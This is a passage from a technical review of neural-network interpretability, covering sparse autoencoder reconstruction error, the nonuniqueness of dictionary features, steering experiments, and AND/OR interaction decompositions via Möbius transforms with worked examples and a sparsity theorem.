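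Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, provide a broader comparison. They trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 directions on 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs, 18 of them for the captions and 12 for the images. They scaled every representation to length 1. The residuals covered these ranges:

| Active directions | Captions | Images |
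|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| 64 | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| 128 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.37 |

With 32 active directions, every image model left a larger residual than every text model. Quadrupling that number reduced the residual by only 10 to 35%, depending on the model. Bangachev and colleagues consider the residuals small enough to support their assumption that each representation is close to a sum of a few attributes, though the captions fit that assumption better than the images do.

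Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied dictionaries for one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. They fitted the unexplained share of variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317),

where N is the number of directions. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 directions and 22% for about a million. Halving the second term takes roughly nine times as many directions, and the first term never shrinks.

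*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2025) also fitted a power law plus a constant, and suggested that part of each activation may have no structure for a dictionary to find. In a control with random Gaussian data, the error fell as a power of dictionary size with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 3% on random data and 16% on real activations. A part of the activations that resembled random data would add a nearly constant term to the fitted curve.

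Superposition forces features to overlap, but no one has derived the constant from the lower bound on that overlap. If p directions of length 1 share m dimensions and p exceeds m, their squared overlaps, counting each pair in both orders, must add up to at least p(p − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5. Reading one feature therefore picks up some of the others. But Shi and colleagues point out that this result limits linear readouts, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear. The bound also depends on how many features the model has, while these experiments varied the size of the dictionary. The constant may not be a true floor either, since it is an extrapolation beyond the dictionary sizes tested.

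The variance measure itself can mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. If that direction has a share s of the variance, then

unexplained share = s × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − s) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

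Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. When s is close to 1, the second term is also small, even if the error elsewhere is large. The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. That unexplained share is about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance.

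Not all published figures have this problem. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2 to 5% higher than the total error, so the curve fitted to Gemma 2 9B is unlikely to be badly distorted. For Qwen Scope, a similar collection, the error outside the dominant direction was about 99 times the total error, but this fell to about 1.03 times once Delisle and Tan excluded the extreme activations, as the collection's developers had done in training.

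### What the remainder contains

Some of the remainder comes from features that the dictionary has already found. With the older penalty on the sum of coefficients, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where a is a feature's true value and z is its coefficient. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so if a is 3 and λ is 0.2, the coefficient is 2.9 and the other 0.1 stays in the remainder.

Other parts are harder for a dictionary to capture. Shi and colleagues list several candidates:

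- Rare features. In tests on synthetic data, dictionaries recovered frequent features much more reliably than rare ones.
- Curved features. One model tracked a character count along a curve in activation space. A dictionary has to approximate such a curve with many straight directions.
- Dense structure. Engels and colleagues modelled an activation as a sparse sum plus a component spread over many dimensions, which a few active directions can't reproduce.

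Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear regression could predict the remainder e from the activation f. The average R² per coordinate was 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the dictionary. A second regression, which predicted only the squared length of e, had an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, so it is fairly easy to tell from an activation how badly a dictionary will reconstruct it. The tokens that were hard to reconstruct were also largely the same for small and large dictionaries.

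A predictable remainder does not show that the dictionary missed a feature. A dictionary that returned exactly 95% of every departure from the baseline would miss no feature, yet a linear rule would perfectly predict the remaining 5%.

New dictionaries trained on the part that the regression could not predict left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for dictionaries trained on the predictable part. With the number of active directions held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to their length.

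### When the remainder is zero

A dictionary can reconstruct data well using the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of the same size on it. Two types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In another synthetic test, matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed the data well by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, but did not recover those directions.

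When the remainder is exactly zero, the coefficients for a given dictionary can be unique. If two different sets of k coefficients produced the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Mendoza-Smith proves that certain dictionaries have no such combination. In these dictionaries, each direction has only a few nonzero entries of similar size, and small groups of directions overlap in few places. Checking the condition for a real dictionary is computationally infeasible in general, and Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design rather than a guarantee for the trained dictionaries.

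The theorem also takes the dictionary as given. Delisle and Tan show that the dictionary itself need not be unique, even for data that vary along only one direction. Let v be that direction, with length 1, and let every activation be a multiple a·v. The obvious dictionary contains v. But take any direction u perpendicular to v, choose an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and define

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
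d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

The two directions lie on either side of v, at an angle θ to it. When they are added, the u parts cancel, so

a·v = (a / (2 cos θ)) · (d₊ + d₋).

This is exact for every θ and every choice of u. Negative values of a need two more directions, −d₊ and −d₋, because the coefficients can't be negative. TopK allows any such pair as long as k is at least 2. Two dictionaries with perpendicular choices of u can look almost unrelated. When θ is 80 degrees, the cosine between a direction from one and a direction from the other has an absolute value of only 0.03.

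The choice matters when researchers remove a component to see what it does. Removing d₊ takes away half of a·v, but it also leaves the u part of d₋ with nothing to cancel it. The squared error perpendicular to v is then (a²/4) · tan² θ. The table gives the results for positive a, with coefficients in units of a and errors in units of a²:

| θ | Each coefficient | Perpendicular error, one removed | Total error, one removed | Total error, both removed |
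|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 80° | 2.88 | 8.04 | 8.29 | 1 |

At 80 degrees, removing one direction causes about eight times as much error as removing both. Most of that error comes from the perpendicular part, which is absent from the original vector, but a researcher would conclude that each direction is extremely important.

Delisle and Tan found evidence of the same effect in real models. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one raised the prediction loss, then looked for matches in dictionaries trained from different random starting points. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many of the unmatched features partly aligned with the dominant direction and jointly reconstructed it. Removing only the part of each top feature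 perpendicular to that direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the average increase in loss in four models, as the cancellation account predicts.

The result depends on the model and the method of removal. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounted for a smaller share of the variance, the top features were highly reproducible. In GPT-2, the share of top features with a match rose from 5.5% to 83% when Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero values with other nonzero values of the same feature instead of with zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was still only 27.5% with that replacement.

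Penalising the sum of the coefficients can reduce the ambiguity. The two coefficients add up to |a| / cos θ, which is smallest when both directions coincide with v, so the penalty favours v itself. Adding such a penalty for GPT-2 raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. However, partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, and the penalty had only made them more reproducible. Even if a rule selects the same components every time, they may not be the ones the network uses.

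Delisle and Tan's preferred remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. With this change, between 73 and 99.5% of top features had a match in the affected models. But the share across whole dictionaries remained between 44 and 68%, so the dominant direction accounts for only part of the instability.

### Reconstruction quality and control over the model

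Even if a small remainder doesn't identify the components, it might still indicate which dictionary is most useful for changing a model's behaviour. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested this on AION-1, a model trained on images and other data from sky surveys. One of the model's inputs is a mask that marks where a survey's software detected an object. Shifting the mask by 25 pixels, with the image unchanged, lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%.

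Kendiukhov tried to undo the effect by adding a vector to the model's internal state. A recovery of 100% would mean that the estimate returned to its value under the correct mask. He trained 15 dictionaries of different sizes, sparsity levels and random seeds, and built a vector from the features in each that responded most selectively to a correct mask. He compared these with simpler vectors of the same length:

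| Source of the added vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 dictionaries | 26.0 to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference between the average states under correct and shifted masks | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1 to 73.4% |

Every dictionary beat the random direction, but 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference of averages, which requires only a subtraction. Reconstruction error did not predict the ranking. The dictionary with the smallest error left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and had a recovery of 53.5%. The one that steered best left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its features were ever active. Principal component analysis with 32 components steered well despite leaving 24% of the variance unexplained.

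Recovery also varied widely by chance, at 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5% for three dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. An experiment with one seed could therefore have supported either side of the argument. The test covers one task in one model, and its result depends on the rule for choosing features as well as on the dictionaries.

Delisle and Tan's results separate those two influences. The researchers tried to switch language models' preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 features ranked most important. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. The dictionaries, and therefore the remainder, stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from choosing different features.

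A remainder's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a report by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split vectors for individual concepts into two parts. One was a sparse combination of directions to which the model's choice of words is especially sensitive, and the other was everything else. The sensitive part contained 6 to 7% of the variance. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%. The report is self-published, concerns proprietary models and has no known replication. Gurnee and colleagues also did not test whether sparse autoencoders miss the sensitive part. But if the result holds, a dictionary could explain more than 90% of the variance in such vectors and still leave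 out most of what determines the model's answer.

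## From one sum to a sum for every subset

Completeness is one equation about the whole vector, and many sets of components satisfy it. Linear additivity adds an equation for every subset of the task's parts.

Suppose the task has n parts, such as the patches of a picture, and let N be the set of all of them. N has 2^n subsets, including the empty set ∅ and N itself. With two parts, the subsets are ∅, each part alone, and both together. Linear additivity in the representation starts from a table that assigns each subset S a vector f̂_S, the representation needed for S. The entry for ∅ is the baseline, and the entry for N is the full representation f. For an image generator, Chen and colleagues find each remaining entry by searching for the vector closest to the baseline that still lets the generator draw the patches in S.

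The decomposition has one component, I(A), for every nonempty set of parts A, and a trigger rule determines which components count for a given S. The requirement is that for every S,

f̂_∅ + (the sum of all I(A) that S triggers) = f̂_S.

The triggered components must sum to f̂_S − f̂_∅ for all 2^n subsets S. This makes the representation additive, but not necessarily the output.

Completeness alone lets all but one of the components be chosen freely. Additivity requires an equation to hold for every subset. The equation for the empty set is always true, so each entry of the vector has 2^n − 1 remaining equations, the same as the number of components. With either of the two usual trigger rules, exactly one set of components satisfies all the equations.

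The main argument for additivity is that it gives each component a definite role. A complete split can consist of two random components and a third computed by subtraction, which reveals nothing about what the network needs to draw only the left half of a picture. Under additivity, every component belongs to a set of parts. This can be checked, because the sum for a subset S of the parts must include the component whenever S triggers it and leave it out otherwise.

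Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, make a similar argument about explanations of a network's output. They mask some of the words in a sentence, or patches in an image, and require the explanation to match the network's output on every masked version, which they say earlier explanation methods couldn't do. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the output towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any of the three removes that contribution.

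### The AND and OR trigger rules

As in the toy generator, S triggers the component for A under the AND rule if S contains all parts of A, and under the OR rule if S contains at least one. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each rule as a function that returns 1 if S triggers the component and 0 otherwise.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the AND and OR rules with a classifier that recognises dogs. A nose, a tongue and a cheek form a snout only when all three are visible, so the snout's contribution follows the AND rule. Either of two spotted regions of fur is enough to show that the dog has speckles, so the speckles' contribution follows the OR rule.

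In a classifier, S is the set of parts shown to the network, while in an image generator it is the set of patches to be drawn. Chen and colleagues argue that OR is the natural rule for generators, because a component that helps to draw several patches must be included in the representation when any one of them is requested.

Under both rules, the full set N triggers every component and the empty set triggers none. The rules also agree on components with only one part. Otherwise, they can differ widely. For example, a picture with nine patches has 511 components, and a request for a single patch triggers one of them under AND but 256 under OR.

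### Computing the components

Under the AND rule, the components follow from the table one at a time, starting with the smallest sets. A single part triggers only its own component, so

I({1}) = f̂_1 − f̂_∅,

where f̂_1 is short for the entry for {1}. Two parts trigger both single-part components and the one they share, so the shared component must be whatever the other two leave unexplained:

I({1, 2}) = f̂_12 − f̂_1 − f̂_2 + f̂_∅.

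*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the same solution for a two-part table with four arbitrary numbers. Larger sets follow the same pattern. Writing |A| for the number of parts in A, the general formula is

I(A) = Σ_{L⊆A} (−1)^{|A|−|L|} f̂_L.

The sum runs over all subsets L of A, including A itself and the empty set. The entry for L has a plus sign if the number of parts in A but not in L is even, and a minus sign if it is odd. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, or inclusion-exclusion. In game theory, where the table lists a single number for how much each group of players can earn together, I(A) is the Harsanyi dividend of the group A. The formula also works when the entries are vectors, because it applies to each coordinate separately.

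Summing I(A) over all subsets A of S, with f̂_∅ as the component for the empty set, confirms the formula. A table entry f̂_L appears once for every A that contains L and is contained in S. If L is smaller than S, half of these sets have an even number of parts beyond L and half have an odd number, so the plus and minus signs cancel. Only f̂_S remains, with a plus sign.

For the OR rule, it is easier to start with the components that S does not trigger. S fails to trigger A exactly when all of A lies outside S. The untriggered components therefore follow an AND rule for the omitted parts. Additivity requires all the components together to sum to f̂_N − f̂_∅ and the triggered ones to sum to f̂_S − f̂_∅, so the untriggered ones must sum to f̂_N − f̂_S. Let L be the set of omitted parts, so that S is N∖L, the set of parts not in L. Then for every L,

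(the sum of I(A) over all nonempty A ⊆ L) = f̂_N − f̂_{N∖L}.

This is the AND problem again, with a new table whose entries are f̂_N − f̂_{N∖L}. Game theorists call the new table the dual of the first. *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025), a mathematical treatment of such games, notes that duality and the Möbius transform are compatible. Putting the dual table into the AND formula produces as many copies of f̂_N with plus signs as with minus signs. They cancel and leave

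I(A) = −Σ_{L⊆A} (−1)^{|A|−|L|} f̂_{N∖L}.

This derivation shows what the components must be if additivity holds. Proving that they do satisfy it takes three steps:

1. By the same cancellation of signs as before, the components that lie entirely inside any set B sum to f̂_N − f̂_{N∖B}.
2. If B is N, this covers all the components, which therefore sum to f̂_N − f̂_∅.
3. If B is N∖S, this covers the components that have no part in S, which therefore sum to f̂_N − f̂_S.

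Subtracting the third result from the second leaves the components with at least one part in S. Their sum is f̂_S − f̂_∅, as required.

The second step also proves completeness, since f̂_N is f and f̂_∅ is the baseline. Completeness is the special case of additivity in which S contains every part, so a researcher who has established additivity doesn't need to test completeness separately.

Chen and colleagues prove the OR result in a similar way, but their proof omits a term. They state that the triggered components sum to f̂_S, but they define the reconstructed vector as that sum plus the baseline. Both can be true only if the baseline is zero. Subtracting f̂_∅ from the stated sum corrects the error and doesn't affect the formula for the components.

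### An example with two parts

Suppose a picture has two patches, and the table is

f̂_∅ = (0, 0, 0), f̂_1 = (2, 1, 0), f̂_2 = (0, 1, 3), f̂_12 = (2, 1, 3).

The first patch needs the first entry of the vector, the second patch needs the third entry, and both need the second entry. The OR formula gives

- I({1}) = f̂_12 − f̂_2 = (2, 0, 0)
- I({2}) = f̂_12 − f̂_1 = (0, 0, 3)
- I({1, 2}) = f̂_1 + f̂_2 − f̂_12 − f̂_∅ = (0, 1, 0).

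The component for the first patch is what the full vector loses when nobody needs that patch any more. The AND formula instead measures what the patch adds to the baseline, and gives (2, 1, 0) for the first patch, (0, 1, 3) for the second and (0, −1, 0) for the pair. Both sets of components reproduce the whole table:

| Subset S | Needed vector | Sum under OR | Sum under AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
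| Second patch | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 3) + (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3) |
| Both | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3) + (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) + (0, −1, 0) |

The OR components represent the second entry as one resource that the patches share. The AND components include a separate copy for each patch and subtract the surplus copy when both patches are present. The OR version is easier to read for this table, but the AND version would be easier if the network needed an entry only when drawing both patches together. Such an entry would be 1 for the pair and 0 otherwise. AND describes it with a single component of 1 for the pair, while OR requires a 1 for each patch and a −1 for the pair.

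Each set of components works only with its own trigger rule. Adding the OR components under the AND rule would give (2, 0, 0) for the first patch instead of (2, 1, 0). Similarly, the AND rule failed in the toy generator at the start because the rule had changed while the components stayed the same.

Game theorists use "additive" in a stricter sense. By the standard definition, which *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) uses, a game is additive if any two groups with no members in common earn together the sum of what they earn separately. The values in the table above aren't additive in this sense because the patches, like the two halves in the toy generator, aren't independent. The component for the pair accounts for the difference.

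### Why the formula fits any table

That component can absorb any difference at all, which is the main limit on what additivity can establish. The derivation never used the fact that the vectors came from a neural network. It works equally well for a table of arbitrary numbers, such as

f̂_∅ = (4, −2, 7), f̂_1 = (−3, 7, 2), f̂_2 = (9, 0, −4), f̂_12 = (1, 6, 6).

The OR components are (−8, 6, 10) for the first part, (4, −1, 4) for the second and (1, 3, −15) for the pair. For the first part alone, the sum is

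(4, −2, 7) + (−8, 6, 10) + (1, 3, −15) = (−3, 7, 2),

which is exactly f̂_1. The sums for the second part and for the pair are exact too. A random number generator could have filled in the table, and the components would still be complete and linearly additive.

The formula is a linear change of coordinates. For any one entry of the vectors, the table is a list of 2^n numbers, or a point in a space with 2^n dimensions. The numbers themselves are one set of coordinates for this point. Another set comes from writing the table as a weighted sum of patterns called unanimity games. The unanimity game for a set T is 1 for every S that contains all of T and 0 for every other S, so it is the AND trigger rule written as a table. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* points out that a game's coordinates in this basis are its Möbius coefficients. Because every table has coordinates in this basis,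 and converting back recovers the original table, the exact match follows from the choice of patterns and provides no evidence about the network.

Other patterns would also match every table exactly. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) lists it as a drawback that the unanimity games aren't orthogonal, and introduces an orthonormal basis for the same space, whose patterns are perpendicular and have length 1. The coordinates in such a basis lack the simple interpretation of the AND and OR components, each of which is either fully present or fully absent for a given S.

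Because the unanimity games aren't perpendicular, components can also be much larger than the table entries they come from. If every table entry lies between 0 and 1, a component for nine parts can be as large as 256, since 256 of the 512 terms in its formula have a plus sign. If the entries have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in a component for k parts is 2^(k/2) times as large, which is about 1.4 times for one part and 23 times for nine. The components still add up exactly to the table entries, including their errors, so checking the sums would not reveal the errors.

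This affects how strong the argument about partial states is. A researcher who knows f̂_∅, f̂_1 and f̂_2 can't use the formula to predict f̂_12, because computing the component for the pair requires f̂_12 itself. Whatever the value of f̂_12, that component makes the sum equal to it. The full set of components summarises 2^n vectors the researcher already had, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. To make a prediction, the researcher would have to compute the components from part of the table and test them on the rest.

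Ren, Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the corresponding result for outputs, saying that matching the network on all 2^n masked inputs guarantees that their explanation "encodes the same logic" as the network. Cheng and colleagues are slightly more cautious, saying that the theorem lets them "roughly" treat the components as patterns that the network uses. But the theorem would hold for any function of the masked inputs, including one that assigned each of them a random score. Both groups also cite sparsity, the finding that only a few components are far from zero. Unlike the exact match, sparsity can provide evidence for their interpretations, because random scores wouldn't generally produce it.

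### Uniqueness and the two choices behind it

Given a table and a trigger rule, the components are unique. Ren, Li and colleagues prove this for the AND rule by induction. The equation for a single part determines that part's component. Once the components for all smaller sets are known, I(A) is the only unknown in the equation for A, so the equation determines it. The same argument, applied to the dual table, covers the OR rule. Additivity therefore rules out every other split that completeness allows.

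Ren, Li and colleagues conclude that the Harsanyi dividend is "the unique metric that satisfies the faithfulness requirement". It is unique once the table and the rule are fixed, but the researcher chooses both.

#### Choosing the table

The table depends on how the researcher divides the task into parts, defines "needs" and chooses the baseline that stands for the absence of everything. In the two-patch example, suppose the baseline is (0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), and the other three vectors stay the same. The OR components are then (2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 0), and so are the AND components. The baseline now contains the shared component, so the two patches look independent. Both versions are complete and additive, but only the version with the zero baseline represents a shared resource.

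When the table contains outputs for masked inputs, the baseline is the set of values that replace the masked words or patches. Ren, Li and colleagues adjust these values to make the components sparser. They call this the safest way to improve an explanation, because it never affects the exact match. The match therefore can't be used to tell which baseline values are right, and they describe choosing the optimal values as an open problem. They start from each variable's average and allow only small changes, so that the value still plausibly represents an absent input.

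#### Choosing the trigger rule

Swapping the meanings of "present" and "absent" turns an OR component into an AND component, as Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*. OR components can also be converted into AND components without redefining either term. The AND component for a set B equals the sum of the OR components for all sets that contain B, with a minus sign if B has an even number of parts. In the two-patch example, the AND component for the first patch is (2, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0), and the AND component for the pair is −(0, 1, 0). The two sets of components therefore contain the same information, but one OR component for five parts becomes 31 AND components, one for each nonempty subset.

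Researchers can also mix the rules, which makes the components ambiguous again. Chen, Lou and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five on-off variables:

(x1 AND x2 AND x3) + (x2 AND x3) + (x3 AND x4) + (x4 OR x5).

As written, the function has three AND components and one OR component. But "x4 OR x5" always equals x4 + x5 − (x4 AND x5), so six AND components also describe the function correctly for all 32 combinations of inputs.

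To use both rules on a real network, Chen, Lou and colleagues divide each number in the table into two shares: half the number plus an adjustable amount γ_S, and half the number minus γ_S. They compute AND components from the first share and OR components from the second. Together, these components reproduce the table exactly for every choice of the γ_S, so the exact match does not determine any of the 2^n adjustable amounts. For this reason, the researchers say that the match is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

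One way to resolve the ambiguity is to choose the γ_S that minimise the sum of the components' absolute values, which favours sparse explanations. Chen, Lou and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model they used to classify sentence sentiment. They ran the search twice on the same sentence with different starting values, and kept the 100 strongest components of each type from each run. Only 21% of the components overlapped. The network and the sentence hadn't changed, so the difference came from the search settling on different solutions. They propose keeping components that also appear in other networks trained on the same task, which uses evidence from outside the table.

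Chen and colleagues use only the OR rule in their image generators, which avoids this ambiguity and makes their components unique. But an AND decomposition of the same table would also be unique, complete and additive, so the case for the OR components depends on the argument that a shared component must be present whenever any patch needs it.

### The cost of a full table

The number of subsets doubles with every additional part:

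| Number of parts | Vectors in the table |
|---|---|
| 9 | 512 |
| 16 | 65,536 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 |

The total computation depends on how much each entry requires. For a classifier, each entry requires one run of the network on a masked input, so the ten patches per image that Ren, Zhang and colleagues use require 1,024 runs. For an image generator, each entry requires a search. Chen and colleagues use 200 to 500 steps of gradient descent per search, depending on the model, so nine patches take between about 100,000 and 250,000 steps for a single picture. With 25 patches, the same procedure would take at least 6.7 billion steps. Treating every pixel as its own part is infeasible even for small images, because a 64-by-64 picture has 4,096 pixels and the number of subsets has 1,234 digits.

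A full decomposition is therefore possible only with a few large parts. The choice of parts also affects the results, because a component can only refer to parts that the researcher has defined. If two objects share a patch, no component can belong to one of them alone.

The decomposition needs far fewer components if large sets have none of their own. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* calls a game k-additive if its Möbius coefficients are zero for every set with more than k members. For a fixed k, the number of coefficients grows only as n^k. With 25 parts and at most two parts per component, 325 components are enough, instead of more than 33 million. Under the AND rule, a researcher can compute them from the entries for single parts and pairs, and under the OR rule from the entries that omit at most two parts.

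Unlike the exact match, a limit of this kind can be wrong. In the two-patch example, allowing only single-part AND components predicts f̂_1 + f̂_2 − f̂_∅ for the pair. With the original baseline, this gives (2, 2, 3), which is wrong in the second entry. With (0, 1, 0) as the baseline, it gives (2, 1, 3), which is correct.

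## Why the number of components matters

The components match any table of outputs exactly, so researchers who treat them as the network's own patterns of inference also rely on sparsity. If a researcher can show or hide each of ten inputs, the table has 1,024 outputs, and a baseline plus 1,023 components only rewrites it. A close match with 30 components would be a finding about the network, because most tables don't allow one.

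### Two functions of n switches

Suppose a device has n switches and outputs 1 if all of them are on and 0 otherwise. Under the AND rule, its output has a single nonzero component, I(N) = 1, where N is the set of all n switches.

Now suppose the device outputs 1 if an odd number of switches are on and 0 if the number is even, a function called parity. Each switch alone has a component of 1. Two switches together give 0, so the pair's component must be 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Three switches give 1, so their shared component must be 1 − 3 × 1 − 3 × (−2) = 4. In general,

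I(A) = (−2)^(|A|−1),

so none of the 2^n − 1 components is zero. With ten switches, 1,023 components with sizes from 1 to 512 have to cancel almost completely to produce an output of 0 or 1.

Both decompositions are complete and linearly additive, but only the first is a useful description. Parity is simple enough to define in one sentence, but it can't be written briefly with AND components.

Other building blocks reverse the result. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses parity functions, each of which equals 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of inputs from a chosen set are present. With these functions, the parity device needs only two terms, a constant of 1/2 and a term of size 1/2 for the full set of switches, while the all-on device needs all 2^n terms, each of size 1/2^n. Whether a decomposition is sparse therefore depends on its building blocks, as it did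 with the choice between AND and OR.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out conditions under which a network has few AND components. Their table holds a single number for each subset of the inputs instead of a vector. This number is usually log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. To obtain the entry for S, they keep the inputs in S and mask the others, replacing them with baseline values. If v(S) is the resulting output, then for every S,

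v(S) = v(∅) + (the sum of I(T) over all nonempty T ⊆ S).

They call this the universal matching property. It is the AND identity from earlier, applied to scalar outputs. The theorem about sparsity adds three conditions:

1. *No high-order components.* The order of a component is its number of inputs, and every component of order greater than some M is zero.
2. *Rising confidence.* Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets of m inputs. This average never falls as m increases.
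3. *Limited loss under masking.* For some positive number p and every m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × ū(m).

Keeping half of the inputs must preserve at least half of the average gain over a fully masked input if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2. Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the first condition by pointing out that a component for 100 inputs would vanish if someone masked any one of them. They regard such a delicate pattern as a form of overfitting that networks don't commonly learn.

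The proof starts from the averages. A random set of m inputs contains all k inputs of a given component with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If A_k is the sum of all components of order k, then

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] × A_k.

The third condition implies that ū(m) is at most m^p × ū(1), which limits how fast the left side can grow. From this, Ren, Gao and colleagues derive that each A_k is at most on the order of n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on how the totals for different orders combine.

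A limit on the total becomes a limit on the count once there is a threshold τ for a "salient" component. If R_k components of order k reach the threshold, their absolute sizes add up to at least τ × R_k. Let η_k be the signed total A_k divided by the total of the absolute sizes. Then

R_k ≤ |A_k| / (τ × |η_k|).

If positive and negative components don't cancel too much, the number of salient components grows like a power of n instead of exponentially. Cancellation weakens the bound quickly. If the positive components of some order add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9, η_k is 1/19, and the bound is 19 times as high as it would be with the same signed total and no cancellation.

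A researcher who knows only n, p and τ can't calculate the theorem's bound, because it also involves η_k and δ, which depend on the components. The theorem connects sparsity with other properties of the same table, some of which are easier to estimate. For example, a researcher can estimate ū(m) from a sample of masked inputs.

The conditions also exclude cases where sparsity can fail. Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to judge the parity of ten-digit binary sequences. It classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, and its value of p was about 9.9 to 19.7. When p is 10, keeping half of the inputs may preserve as little as 0.1% of the average gain. They argue that parity is not a typical classification task. They say sparsity can also fail with noisy outputs, periodic functions of the inputs, and OR relations among many inputs, as when a network recognises sky from any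 one of many blue patches.

### How many components the networks had

To count components, Ren, Gao and colleagues gave three language models the openings of passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had them predict the next word. Ten meaningful words in each opening served as the inputs, and the other words stayed in place. A component counted as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest component for that sentence. They also tested a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, on tabular data about television news, with a threshold of 10%. In each case, 1,024 components were possible, including the empty one:

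| Network | Salient components, mean ± standard deviation | Mean upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 ± 52 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 ± 40 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 ± 26 | 184 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 54 ± 37 | 229 |

The standard deviation for OPT-1.3B is larger than the mean, so some sentences must have had far more than 29 components. Ren, Gao and colleagues plotted components by size, instead of counting them, for older networks that classified handwritten digits, faces, 3D shapes and tabular data. The sizes fell steeply, and most were close to zero.

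The conditions held for most sentences. The value of p was about 0.9 to 1.5, and the average output rose steadily with the number of visible words in 85 to 90% of cases. The remaining sentences had more salient components, between 43 and 80 on average, but these were still a small share of the 1,024. A steady rise in average output therefore isn't necessary for sparsity. However, the sample excluded sentences for which a model predicted a word such as "the", and those for which masking all ten words made too little difference to its score.

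The 5% threshold also has a weakness, because the number of components that pass it doesn't show what the discarded ones would have contributed. For parity with ten switches, the largest component is 512, so the threshold is 25.6 and only 386 of the 1,023 components pass. Each of those 386 involves at least six switches, so together they predict 0 whenever five or fewer switches are on, which is wrong if the number of switches on is odd. Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that a component is a sum of many terms with alternating signs, so a tiny but nonzero result would be a coincidence. On this view, most of the discarded components are exactly zero. The argument works only if the outputs contain no noise.

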